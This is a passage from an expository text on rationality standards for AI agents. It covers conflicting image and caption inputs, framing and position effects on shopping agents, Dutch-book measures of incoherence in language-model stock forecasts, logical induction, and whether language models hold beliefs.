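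### When only one source counts

Sometimes an agent should use only one of its sources. If a user asks what a caption says, the picture above it is irrelevant. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report either the image or the caption. Nearly all were less accurate than when given only the requested source, and most wrong answers named what the other source showed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision kept reporting the image when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL tended to report the caption when asked about tiny, low-resolution images, but was more balanced elsewhere.

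The models had the relevant information but failed later, when selecting the source that the question asked about. Hua and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and on one set of images it could tell almost perfectly whether image and caption matched, and could also recover what each showed. The team found one component in Qwen2.5-VL that favoured whichever source the user had requested, and multiplying its output by ten improved accuracy on nearly all the sets of images.

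This violates invariance to irrelevant context, the third of Jiang and colleagues' axioms. The violation is unusually clear because the question determines what is irrelevant.

### The same dilemma as text, caption and image

The format of a problem should also be irrelevant, provided the agent can read it. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on moral dilemmas in three formats. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it saw a scene styled like a sandbox video game, with the description written in the picture. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out its text, then decided from what it had written. Caption mode separates the effects of extra detail from those of looking at a picture.

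In one set of dilemmas, the models had to decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, with the ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranging from 1:10 to 10:1. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. In image mode, it acted 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted in text mode but almost always acted in image mode, even when that meant sacrificing ten people to save one. Caption mode mostly gave the same results as text mode, so extra detail does not explain the change. Illegible writing does not explain it either, because when the models copied out the text in the images, their copies were over 95% similar to the original.

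A flat response can be rational. An agent that thinks it wrong to sacrifice anyone will refuse at every ratio, and a utility function can represent that view. LLaVA's answers in text mode look roughly like this. But no utility function defined over the lives at stake can represent an agent whose choices depend on the numbers when they appear in text and not when they appear in an image. A user can object to this inconsistency even if they disagree with both answers.

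Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger fast, intuitive processing, as some psychologists think they do in people, and that developers have done most of their safety training on text. The experiment does not test the analogy with human intuition. The training explanation fits better with the fact that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer in text and caption mode but almost never in image mode.

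The effect was not universal. Gemini's sensitivity to the numbers was fairly consistent across formats, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The results show that good performance on typed dilemmas doesn't guarantee good performance with pictures, but they are weaker evidence of how common the problem is now, because none of the six models is a current frontier model.

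### Position and labels on a shopping page

Shopping agents face a milder version of the problem on every page, because some product has to appear first. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. An agent bought one based on a screenshot. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 such pages for each of eight kinds of product.

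To separate the influences, they fitted a model in which each product has a score U, and the probability of buying product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

The score is a sum of terms for position, labels, price, rating and reviews. All three agents favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. If Claude had a 4.5% chance of selecting a product in the bottom right corner, moving that product to the middle of the top row would make the chance about five times as high.

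The fitted scores also show how much more a seller can charge for a product in a better position. For Claude, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the price term is −1.623 times the logarithm of the price. A seller whose product moves into the top row can therefore multiply its price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, without losing sales. The multiplier is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini.

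The "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the agent, and the "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. The effects of position and these labels persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so they don't come from how the agents process the screenshot. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

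Expected utility theory permits any way of breaking a tie, so choosing the first of several equally good products is rational. Evidence that position affects choices therefore shows a fault only if the agent gives something up to choose a product in a particular position, which is why the price comparison is useful.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such sacrifices more directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. That price increase is the sentence's price-equivalent. They also varied which product came first so that position would not distort the average.

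At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a 1.6% price increase cancelled the advantage, so the scarcity claim mattered little unless prices were nearly equal. When one description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it, GPT-4o chose the first only 72% of the time at equal prices, but it took a 22.3% price increase to bring that down to half. Testing only at equal prices would therefore have wrongly suggested that the scarcity claim had the stronger effect.

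Being listed first was also worth a price difference of at most 3.2% for the models that responded strongly to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and over 80% for two models that hardly responded to price. Most of these figures are far smaller than those from the eight-product shop, which involved different models and a different choice. When two products are nearly identical, price is almost the only basis for choosing, so even a small price difference can outweigh position.

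### When a choice of words carries information

Much of this evidence assumes that position, labels and wording are irrelevant, which is open to dispute. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that equivalent descriptions of a problem should always lead to the same decision, a requirement called description invariance. Sher and McKenzie, in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, point out that a description usually comes from a speaker who chose it. If speakers choose their words differently in different circumstances, a listener can learn from the choice.

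Saying that a research team succeeds on 60% of its projects is logically equivalent to saying that it fails on 40%. But people are more likely to mention the success rate if the team impresses them, and the failure rate if it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose that speakers cite the success rate for 80% of good teams and 50% of poor ones. A listener who starts at even odds and hears the success rate should raise the probability that the team is good to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. The listener is therefore right to respond differently to the two descriptions.

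Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a condition stricter than logical equivalence, which they called information equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent when the listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Responding differently to two descriptions counts against the listener's rationality only when they meet this condition.

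Recent evidence suggests that people do read descriptions this way. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave adults a report that girls are as good as boys at maths, or that boys are as good as girls. The sentence "girls are just as good as boys" makes boys the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, people who were better at detecting such implications in a separate test were more likely to say that the group used as the standard had more natural ability. So this framing effect partly reflects skill with language. These people did not necessarily judge well, though, because they had been told that the two groups performed equally, and an agent can notice what a speaker implies without believing it.

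The same objection applies to shopping agents. Shops usually put better matches near the top of a page, and a platform's "Overall Pick" label may well reflect sales or reviews. An agent that did not know they had been randomised could reasonably treat both position and label as evidence. One of Buecheler and colleagues' comparisons supports this reading, because GPT-4o apparently responded to a recommendation's relevance to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price of headphones but only 1.9% of the price of a coffee machine, for which a recommendation from suitable experts was worth 21.6%.

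But the objection cannot justify three agents preferring three different sets of columns, since no fact about shop layouts would support all three. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, although the pages had not changed. And when the user has said to ignore position, an agent's reliance on it can no longer be defended as a helpful inference.

The gap between "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" is also hard to defend as an inference. Nearly every seller would prefer the flattering version, so its use reveals little about the product, hardly enough to be worth a fifth of the price. Llama-3.3-70B placed no value on the flattering wording.

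Sher and McKenzie say it is an open question whether the argument about speakers extends to choices between a safe option and a gamble. In the classic problem of this kind, 600 people face a disease. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read that 200 will be saved, and the gamble when they read that 400 will die.

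If wording matters only as a hint, it is a noisy source, and under the rule for combining evidence it should lose influence as the agent gets better information. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports a relevant test, in which six models chose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios about outbreaks, savings, storms and wildfires. Each scenario had a gain and a loss version. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of cards with facts such as cost, timing and reliability.

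Without cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. GPT-4o mini's gap fell from 60 points with no cards to 36 with two, then rose to 66 with four, so more facts did not make it less sensitive to the wording.

The declines are weaker evidence for the hint theory than they seem, because the prompt's format also changed when cards were available. In addition, most of the facts counted against the gamble, and a model that chooses the safe option nearly every time can show almost no framing gap. Still, GPT-4o mini's result is hard to explain as a sensible use of hints.

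### A workable test of irrelevance

Testers can't directly observe whether a detail changes an agent's expected utilities, but they can make the detail uninformative by assigning it at random and telling the agent so. For example, the prompt could state that a coin flip decided the order of the products or the wording of the figures. The agent then can't infer anything from a speaker's choice, because no speaker made one. If its decision still depends on the detail, Sher and McKenzie's defence doesn't apply. Allouah and colleagues come close to this test by telling the agent to ignore position, but they don't tell it why.

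The agent might not believe the statement about the coin flip. A tester can partly check for this by comparing the effect with and without the statement. If the effect disappears when the statement is included, the agent was probably drawing an inference.

The test also needs a limit on how large an effect is acceptable, because some variation comes from sampling. Chandramouli and Gernand counted a model as unaffected only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its framing gap lay between −10 and +10 points. This is stricter than requiring only that the difference not be significant, which a tester can always achieve by running too few trials. An agent that chooses each option about half the time needs at least 190 or so runs per wording to pass, even if the measured gap is zero. The 10-point limit is arbitrary, and where money is at stake a price-equivalent is a better guide, since it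 shows what the agent would give up.

New scenarios are safer tests than famous ones because a model may have read about a famous one, such as the disease problem, many times. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises the possibility that models have learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out and respond to match. In that study, framing affected gpt-oss-120B more in an unfamiliar scenario than in the classic one, so a memorised answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the study used only one scenario of each kind, and a model could apply a general pattern learned from framing experiments to a new scenario.

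Finally, the tester should also change something that matters. Gibberish in the instructions had almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT in the tasks with their own layouts, but real instructions had just as little effect. For the invoice agent, a tester could randomise the colour of the letterhead, say so in the prompt, and separately replace the supplier's account number with a stranger's. An agent that pays every time passes the colour test, but it ignores the account number too, so the pass doesn't show that it can tell what is relevant.

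## Probabilities that cannot be exploited by bets

An agent can ignore every irrelevant detail and still hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose one user asks the invoice agent how likely an invoice is to be genuine, another asks how likely the same invoice is to be a forgery, and the agent answers 0.6 to both. Both answers might stay the same whatever the font or wording, but the first implies a credence c of 0.6 that the invoice is genuine and the second implies 0.4, so there is no single value of c to use in the expected-utility formula. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a test for such conflicts that uses imaginary bets.

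### De Finetti's theorem

A bet with stake b on an event pays b if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the agent's probability for the event is p, the bet is worth b·p to it on average, so it should be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. A trader could therefore sell the invoice agent two $1 bets, one on "genuine" and one on "forged", for 60 cents each. The agent pays $1.20 and exactly one bet returns $1, so it loses 20 cents whether the invoice is genuine or forged. These bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss.

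De Finetti's theorem applies to any finite list of events with known logical relationships. No Dutch book exists against an agent's probabilities for those events if and only if some probability function assigns exactly those numbers. De Finetti called such probabilities coherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct bets against an agent that breaks any of the rules of probability. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to something certain, the trader buys a bet on it for 90 cents and collects $1. If A and B can't both happen, and the agent's probability for "A or B" differs from the sum of its probabilities for A and for B, the trader buys the cheaper of the bet on "A or B" and the pair of separate bets, and sells the other. The argument also depends on the converse, that coherent agents don't face certain losses. Hájek points out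 in a survey also titled *Dutch Book Arguments* that if they did, the argument would give nobody a reason to be coherent.

Savage's theorem also derives a probability function from an agent's choices, but it requires the agent to have preferences over every conceivable act. De Finetti's theorem requires only that the agent set a price for each event on the list, but it does not derive utilities.

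### Finding the largest sure profit

Language models rarely give perfectly coherent answers, so a simple pass or fail is not very informative. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per unit of total stake. In one of their examples, a model gave these probabilities for z, a stock's return on a standardised scale:

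- z falls between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- z falls between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- z falls between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833. The trader buys bets on the two narrow ranges and sells a bet on the wide one, with a stake of one third on each. The purchases cost 0.7833/3, or about 0.2611, and the sale brings in 0.8167/3, or about 0.2722. If z is between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third on one of the narrow bets and owes a third on the wide one. If z falls outside that range, no bet pays. Either way, the trader keeps about 0.0111.

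With more events the best bets are harder to spot, but a linear program can find them. This is an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. Let the outcomes j be the finest possibilities that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the trader's stake on event i, with a negative stake for a sale. Then

largest sure profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

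The sum is the trader's profit in outcome j, and the trader chooses stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome. Total stakes must be limited because the trader could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet. A computer can solve this problem by finding the largest t for which some allowed set of stakes gives a profit of at least t in every outcome.

The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. It is the smallest ε such that changing each probability by at most ε can make the whole set coherent. In the example, adding 0.0111 to the first two probabilities and subtracting it from the third gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. The first two now sum to the third, apart from rounding.

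### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, with two random stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. In each prompt, they gave the model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and asked for the probability of one event on the next trading day. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

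The mean sure profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, answering 0.5 to all 14 questions would allow a sure profit of 0.25. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, did better than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A trader could still have guaranteed a profit of at least 1% of the stake on 6 of its 100 stock-days. Rounding can't explain this, since the models answered to four decimal places, which allows a profit of at most 0.00005.

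A trader could profit more from GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities when some questions linked two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar showed the model the histories of both stocks, then asked about each stock alone and about joint events, such as both returns falling below −1. Adding the joint events raised the mean profit by 0.0024, which was more than the profit in the original test. Some increase would be expected because extra events can only give the trader more opportunities. But the profit also rose, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, when the researchers kept the number of events the same and chose joint events whose probabilities had to add up to that of one of the single-stock events.

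The profit also depended on the prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, including a count of how often past returns fell in each range reduced the profit, while telling the model to do that count itself and then apply its judgement raised the profit considerably. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. So relevant information can make forecasts less coherent, although it might still make them more accurate.

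Grouping the questions helped most. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the profit, and asking all 14 questions at once brought it almost to zero. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical across all five runs. The inconsistency therefore came mostly from stable answers that did not fit together, rather than from random variation.

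Finally, the researchers added a short note from the user to the prompt. Some notes raised the profit by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from notes in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%, or felt optimistic about the stock. Notes that the user had drunk coffee or had a phone battery at 70% also raised the profit. The notes that mention 70% may do this by raising every answer. For example, if a note moves the model's probability for an event from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the complement at 0.7, the two add up to 1.1. This test avoids the usual dispute about whether a detail is irrelevant. Optimism might be evidence about a stock, but evidence that makes a rise more likely must make its complement less likely by the same amount.

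### Coherence and accuracy

The calculation doesn't require data on later outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to returns two, five and ten years ahead, where they found mean profits of 0.007 to 0.008. For a fixed set of events, the calculation also checks every implication of the probability rules. Suppose an invoice can come from at most one of three suppliers, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.5. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three add up to 1.5, so a trader who sells the agent a one-third stake on each supplier makes at least 0.167. A test that compared answers two at a time would miss this. The Dutch-book tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), for example, cover relabelled events, nested events and complements.

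Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatist who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but no Dutch book exists against it.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91 across the 15 models. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while profits differed by a factor of nearly 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Several models had training data from after the forecast dates, which may have inflated their measured accuracy.

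Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar but less uniform pattern. They wrote ten checks for forecasts of real events, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Forecasts failed a check if they were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction platforms.

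Some checks predicted accuracy better than others. The best predictor was the rule that P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B). Across forecasters, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that violated the negation rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

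Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making its forecasts coherent. Their program took a question, generated logically related ones, collected GPT-4o mini's forecasts for all of them and adjusted the forecasts to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks that the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The correlation between coherence and accuracy therefore probably arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

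This is compatible with a mathematical result that *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends from earlier work. Moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the total squared error whatever happens. But the guaranteed improvement can be very small. In the stock example, each of three probabilities moves by 0.0111, so the total squared error falls by 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004. At the Brier scores in that experiment, three forecasts would have a total error of about 0.6. The guarantee also covers only the total, so the forecast the user asked for can get worse while the related ones improve.

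### Whether a sure loss matters when nobody bets

Andrews and Sarkar use the profits only to measure incoherence. No trader was taking money from these models, which raises an old objection to Dutch book arguments that an incoherent agent need not lose money. It can refuse to bet, or never meet anyone clever enough to exploit it. A trader who took the opposite side of all an exploiter's bets would even give the agent a sure gain, which Hájek has called a "Czech book".

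The usual reply comes from Frank Ramsey, the British philosopher who described such bets in the 1920s. In his view, the loss is only a symptom of the underlying fault, which is that an incoherent agent values the same thing differently depending on how it is presented. In the stock example, the two narrow bets together pay what the wide bet pays in every outcome, yet the model's prices for the pair and the wide bet are 0.7833 and 0.8167. On this reading, incoherence violates Jiang and colleagues' second axiom, which forbids inconsistency between equivalent descriptions.

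The reply assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might sensibly accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Replacing dollars with utilities removes the problem, but the argument then relies on expected utility theory for its notion of a fair bet. Hájek adds that utilities are usually defined through a theorem like Savage's, which already provides the probabilities. The Dutch book argument that every rational agent must be coherent therefore gives little independent support to expected utility. The linear program is still useful to anyone who already accepts the rules of probability.

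Testing coherence across separate sessions raises a different difficulty. The philosopher David Christensen observed that a husband and wife can have beliefs that jointly expose them to a Dutch book without either being irrational. He was arguing that one person's beliefs at different times need not match, but the point also applies to sessions with no shared memory, since 14 sessions are perhaps more like 14 people than one. Andrews recommends testing coherence only within a fixed role, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it is not obvious that a model's answers in two different roles should agree.

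The stock experiment met that condition, because every session had the same role and the same data. The repeated answers were also nearly always identical, so the sessions don't resemble people with different opinions. It is less clear that the answers all express one set of beliefs held by the model, and stated probabilities may not be beliefs at all. But a company that acts on all 14 answers is exposed to the conflict between them even if they don't express one set of beliefs.

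### Logical omniscience

Coherence also requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. No real agent can do this. The requirement follows from the rules of probability, under which a logical truth has probability 1 and a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. If that digit is a 7, this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the sense that it can't be false while 1 + 1 = 2 is true. A coherent agent must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who hasn't computed the digit would more sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10%.

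They also mention the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2016 had plenty of evidence but no proof. If it follows from the axioms of mathematics, a mathematician who in 2016 was certain of the axioms but only 95% sure of the hypothesis was irrational by the standard of full coherence.

This standard is even stranger when thinking is expensive. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) takes up a problem Savage raised about someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires this person to compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize.

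Hájek answers that Dutch book arguments describe an ideal for logically omniscient agents. But an ideal can be a poor guide for anyone who falls short of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a person who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, can avoid a sure loss only by assigning it a probability of 0 or 1. An intermediate probability is incoherent, but it reflects the person's evidence better than a lucky guess would.

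Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. With 30 unrelated yes-or-no events, there are over a billion possible outcomes, and the linear program needs a constraint for each. This difficulty doesn't excuse the errors in the stock forecasts, which only required adding up four ranges.

### Logical induction

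Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that learn logical facts over time. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proven theorems.

The standard considers only traders that a computer can run efficiently, meaning that the time they take to choose their trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Only gains and losses that the theorems so far have not ruled out count as possible. A reasoner that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

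Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on after risking only a finite amount, so the reasoner fails the standard. A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once deduction establishes that at least one of A and B is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which statement is true.

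A trader's orders must also vary continuously with prices. Without this restriction, no reasoner could meet the standard for statements such as "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents, the share pays $1 and everyone should buy; at or above 50 cents, it pays nothing and everyone should sell. If a trader's orders change continuously from buying to selling, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

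Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard for any process of deduction. Roughly, the program combines more and more traders into one and each day finds prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. Its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit, and it learns many patterns before the deductive process proves them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the program eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a remote digit is a 7, which is sensible even though full coherence forbids it.

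A limited reasoner does not have to know every logical consequence, but it must eventually learn any pattern that an efficient trader could keep exploiting. The weakness of this standard is that it sets no deadline. A finite run of bad prices allows only a finite profit, so a logical inductor can give incoherent answers for any finite number of days. For the same reason, no finite record of a language model's answers could show that the model violates the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it includes no method for choosing what to reason about.

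### Bounded Dutch books

A researcher can test Dragonevskiy's standard, from September 2026, on a finite set of answers. A model meets the standard to degree (k, ε) if no trader can guarantee a profit above ε by combining at most k statements connected by a rule of inference. With k = 2, the trader can compare a statement with its negation or a paraphrase. With k = 3, the trader can also check whether a model that ranks A above B and B above C ranks A above C. The agent with three suppliers at 0.5 each would pass at k = 2 but fail if the trader could bet on all three.

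The largest sure profit never falls as k increases, and it reaches the full Dutch-book profit when k covers every statement. For any fixed k, a computer can do the check in a reasonable time. A limited reasoner therefore has to keep small groups of related beliefs coherent, but it may overlook conflicts that appear only in larger groups. Dragonevskiy offers this as a definition of understanding, which is a much stronger claim than calling it a standard of coherence.

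The standard also covers the same statement in different formats. In a test of four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a trader's median profit from bets within a single format was at most 0.024. But when the trader could bet on a yes-or-no question in Russian against a true-or-false question in English, the mean profit against the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.064, and the profit was above 0.25 on 13% of statements. This model's conflicts were concentrated in comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, while its answers on capital cities were almost perfectly coherent.

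Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training encourages these conflicts between formats. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Three quarters of those who assert it write formally, and three quarters of those who deny it write casually. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.75 in a formal context and 0.25 in a casual one, and more data of the same kind would not remove the gap. Both numbers are correct as predictions of what the writer will say. But when a user asks whether the claim is true, the user's style is no evidence either way, and a trader could sell the model a bet on the claim at 0.75 and buy the same bet back at 0.25.

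Training a model against the trader can reduce the trader's profit, but it needs a second objective to keep the probabilities accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on true facts and penalised it for the trader's best profit. The median profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs the model became coherent without being accurate, either by assigning everything a probability of 0.5 or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. With a second penalty for inaccurate probabilities, the profit was 0.0015, eight of ten runs were stable, and factual accuracy was 85%, compared with 83% without the trader.

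Extreme answers also cast doubt on some of the low scores before training. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain of almost everything, even though some questions were about invented people and objects, where 0.5 would have been the honest answer. A trader cannot exploit a model that is certain a made-up claim is true and its negation is false.

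## Acting on the probabilities one states

An agent's stated probabilities can be coherent and still have no effect on what it does. Suppose the invoice agent always gives probabilities for "genuine" and "forged" that add up to 1, but pays every invoice regardless. No Dutch book exists against its probabilities, yet they don't explain its payments. Expected utility theory requires an agent's choices to fit some credence, but doesn't require the agent to be able to state that credence. A further criterion is that an agent's stated beliefs should explain its choices. This assumes that the agent has beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether language models do.

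### Whether language models have beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish irrational systems from arational ones. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. They argue that a language model is arational after pre-training, the stage in which it only learns to predict text. A belief is defective just by being false. But if a pre-trained model's false representation of the world improves its predictions, the representation is not defective, so it is not a belief. The training text also contradicts itself, so there is no reason to expect a model of that text to be coherent.

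Developers usually train a model further, partly by rewarding answers that people rate as truthful. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give the model's internal states the aim of being true. Coherence norms then apply, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. They say the same of models trained on text selected for truth and models that receive camera images of their surroundings. They concede that human raters reward answers the raters believe to be true, which may connect the model's states too weakly to the truth.

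Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, would not rule out beliefs in a pre-trained model. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people still track the truth in many areas because it helps them survive. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps predict text. Whether a model does this depends on what is inside it, and they propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like:

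- Accuracy: it is mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and no single condition is enough. For example, other researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe was detecting something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak,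 because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as a representation of the truth.

The use condition matters most for an agent's choices. Researchers can test it by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers get worse, but the test requires access to the model's internals. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because nobody can really pay a model for winning a bet.

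Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless define a model's credence in a claim from its probable answers to a yes-or-no question:

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Under one definition of credence, if a model has a 60% chance of answering with some form of "yes", a 20% chance of answering with some form of "no", and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This definition fails for a model that lies, and it leaves open whether the model acts on the resulting number. Most experiments ask the model for a probability, but that doesn't show whether the model acts on it either.

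### Perturbed utility maximisers

To test whether a stated probability explains an agent's choices, a researcher needs some assumption about how beliefs lead to choices. Exact expected-utility maximisation is a poor candidate, because random sampling alone can make a language agent choose differently in identical situations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a weaker assumption. They treat the agent as choosing how often to take each action. If qₐ is the probability of taking action a, a perturbed utility maximiser chooses these probabilities to maximise

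Σₐ qₐ·EU(a) − C(q)

Here C is strictly convex, so the agent may do best by spreading probability over several actions. With one common choice of C, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(EU(a)). Given the utilities in the invoice example, an agent with a credence of 0.95 would then pay 27% of the time, and one with a credence of 0.99 would pay 80% of the time. An exact maximiser would never pay at 0.95 and would always pay at 0.99.

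As C shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches exact maximisation. Other choices of C describe agents that stay close to a default policy, have limited attention, or prepare for the worst of several possible utility functions. An agent that fits no version of this model is therefore doing something worse than occasionally choosing the second-best action.

The researchers don't need to know the utility function, but they require that it depend only on the action (such as "pay") and the true state (such as "genuine"), not on the raw observation (such as the scan). Without this restriction, some utility function would fit any behaviour. For example, if an agent paid every invoice with a blue letterhead and no others, a preference for paying blue invoices would explain its behaviour without any beliefs about forgery.

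The restriction can make an honest agent appear to misreport its beliefs. Suppose a medical agent underestimates how much age raises the risk of a disease, and is also reluctant to diagnose older patients because treatment is harder on them. Its decisions then carry information about age, and so about the disease, that its stated probabilities lack. Yamin and colleagues would attribute that information to the agent's beliefs, although the agent may be reporting them honestly. They accept this because nobody could use the agent's behaviour to tell the two explanations apart.

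### Two tests of a stated probability

The researchers give the model a description of a case and ask for a probability. In a separate context, with no record of that answer, they give it the same description and ask for a decision. They know the true state but do not tell the model. They then run two tests.

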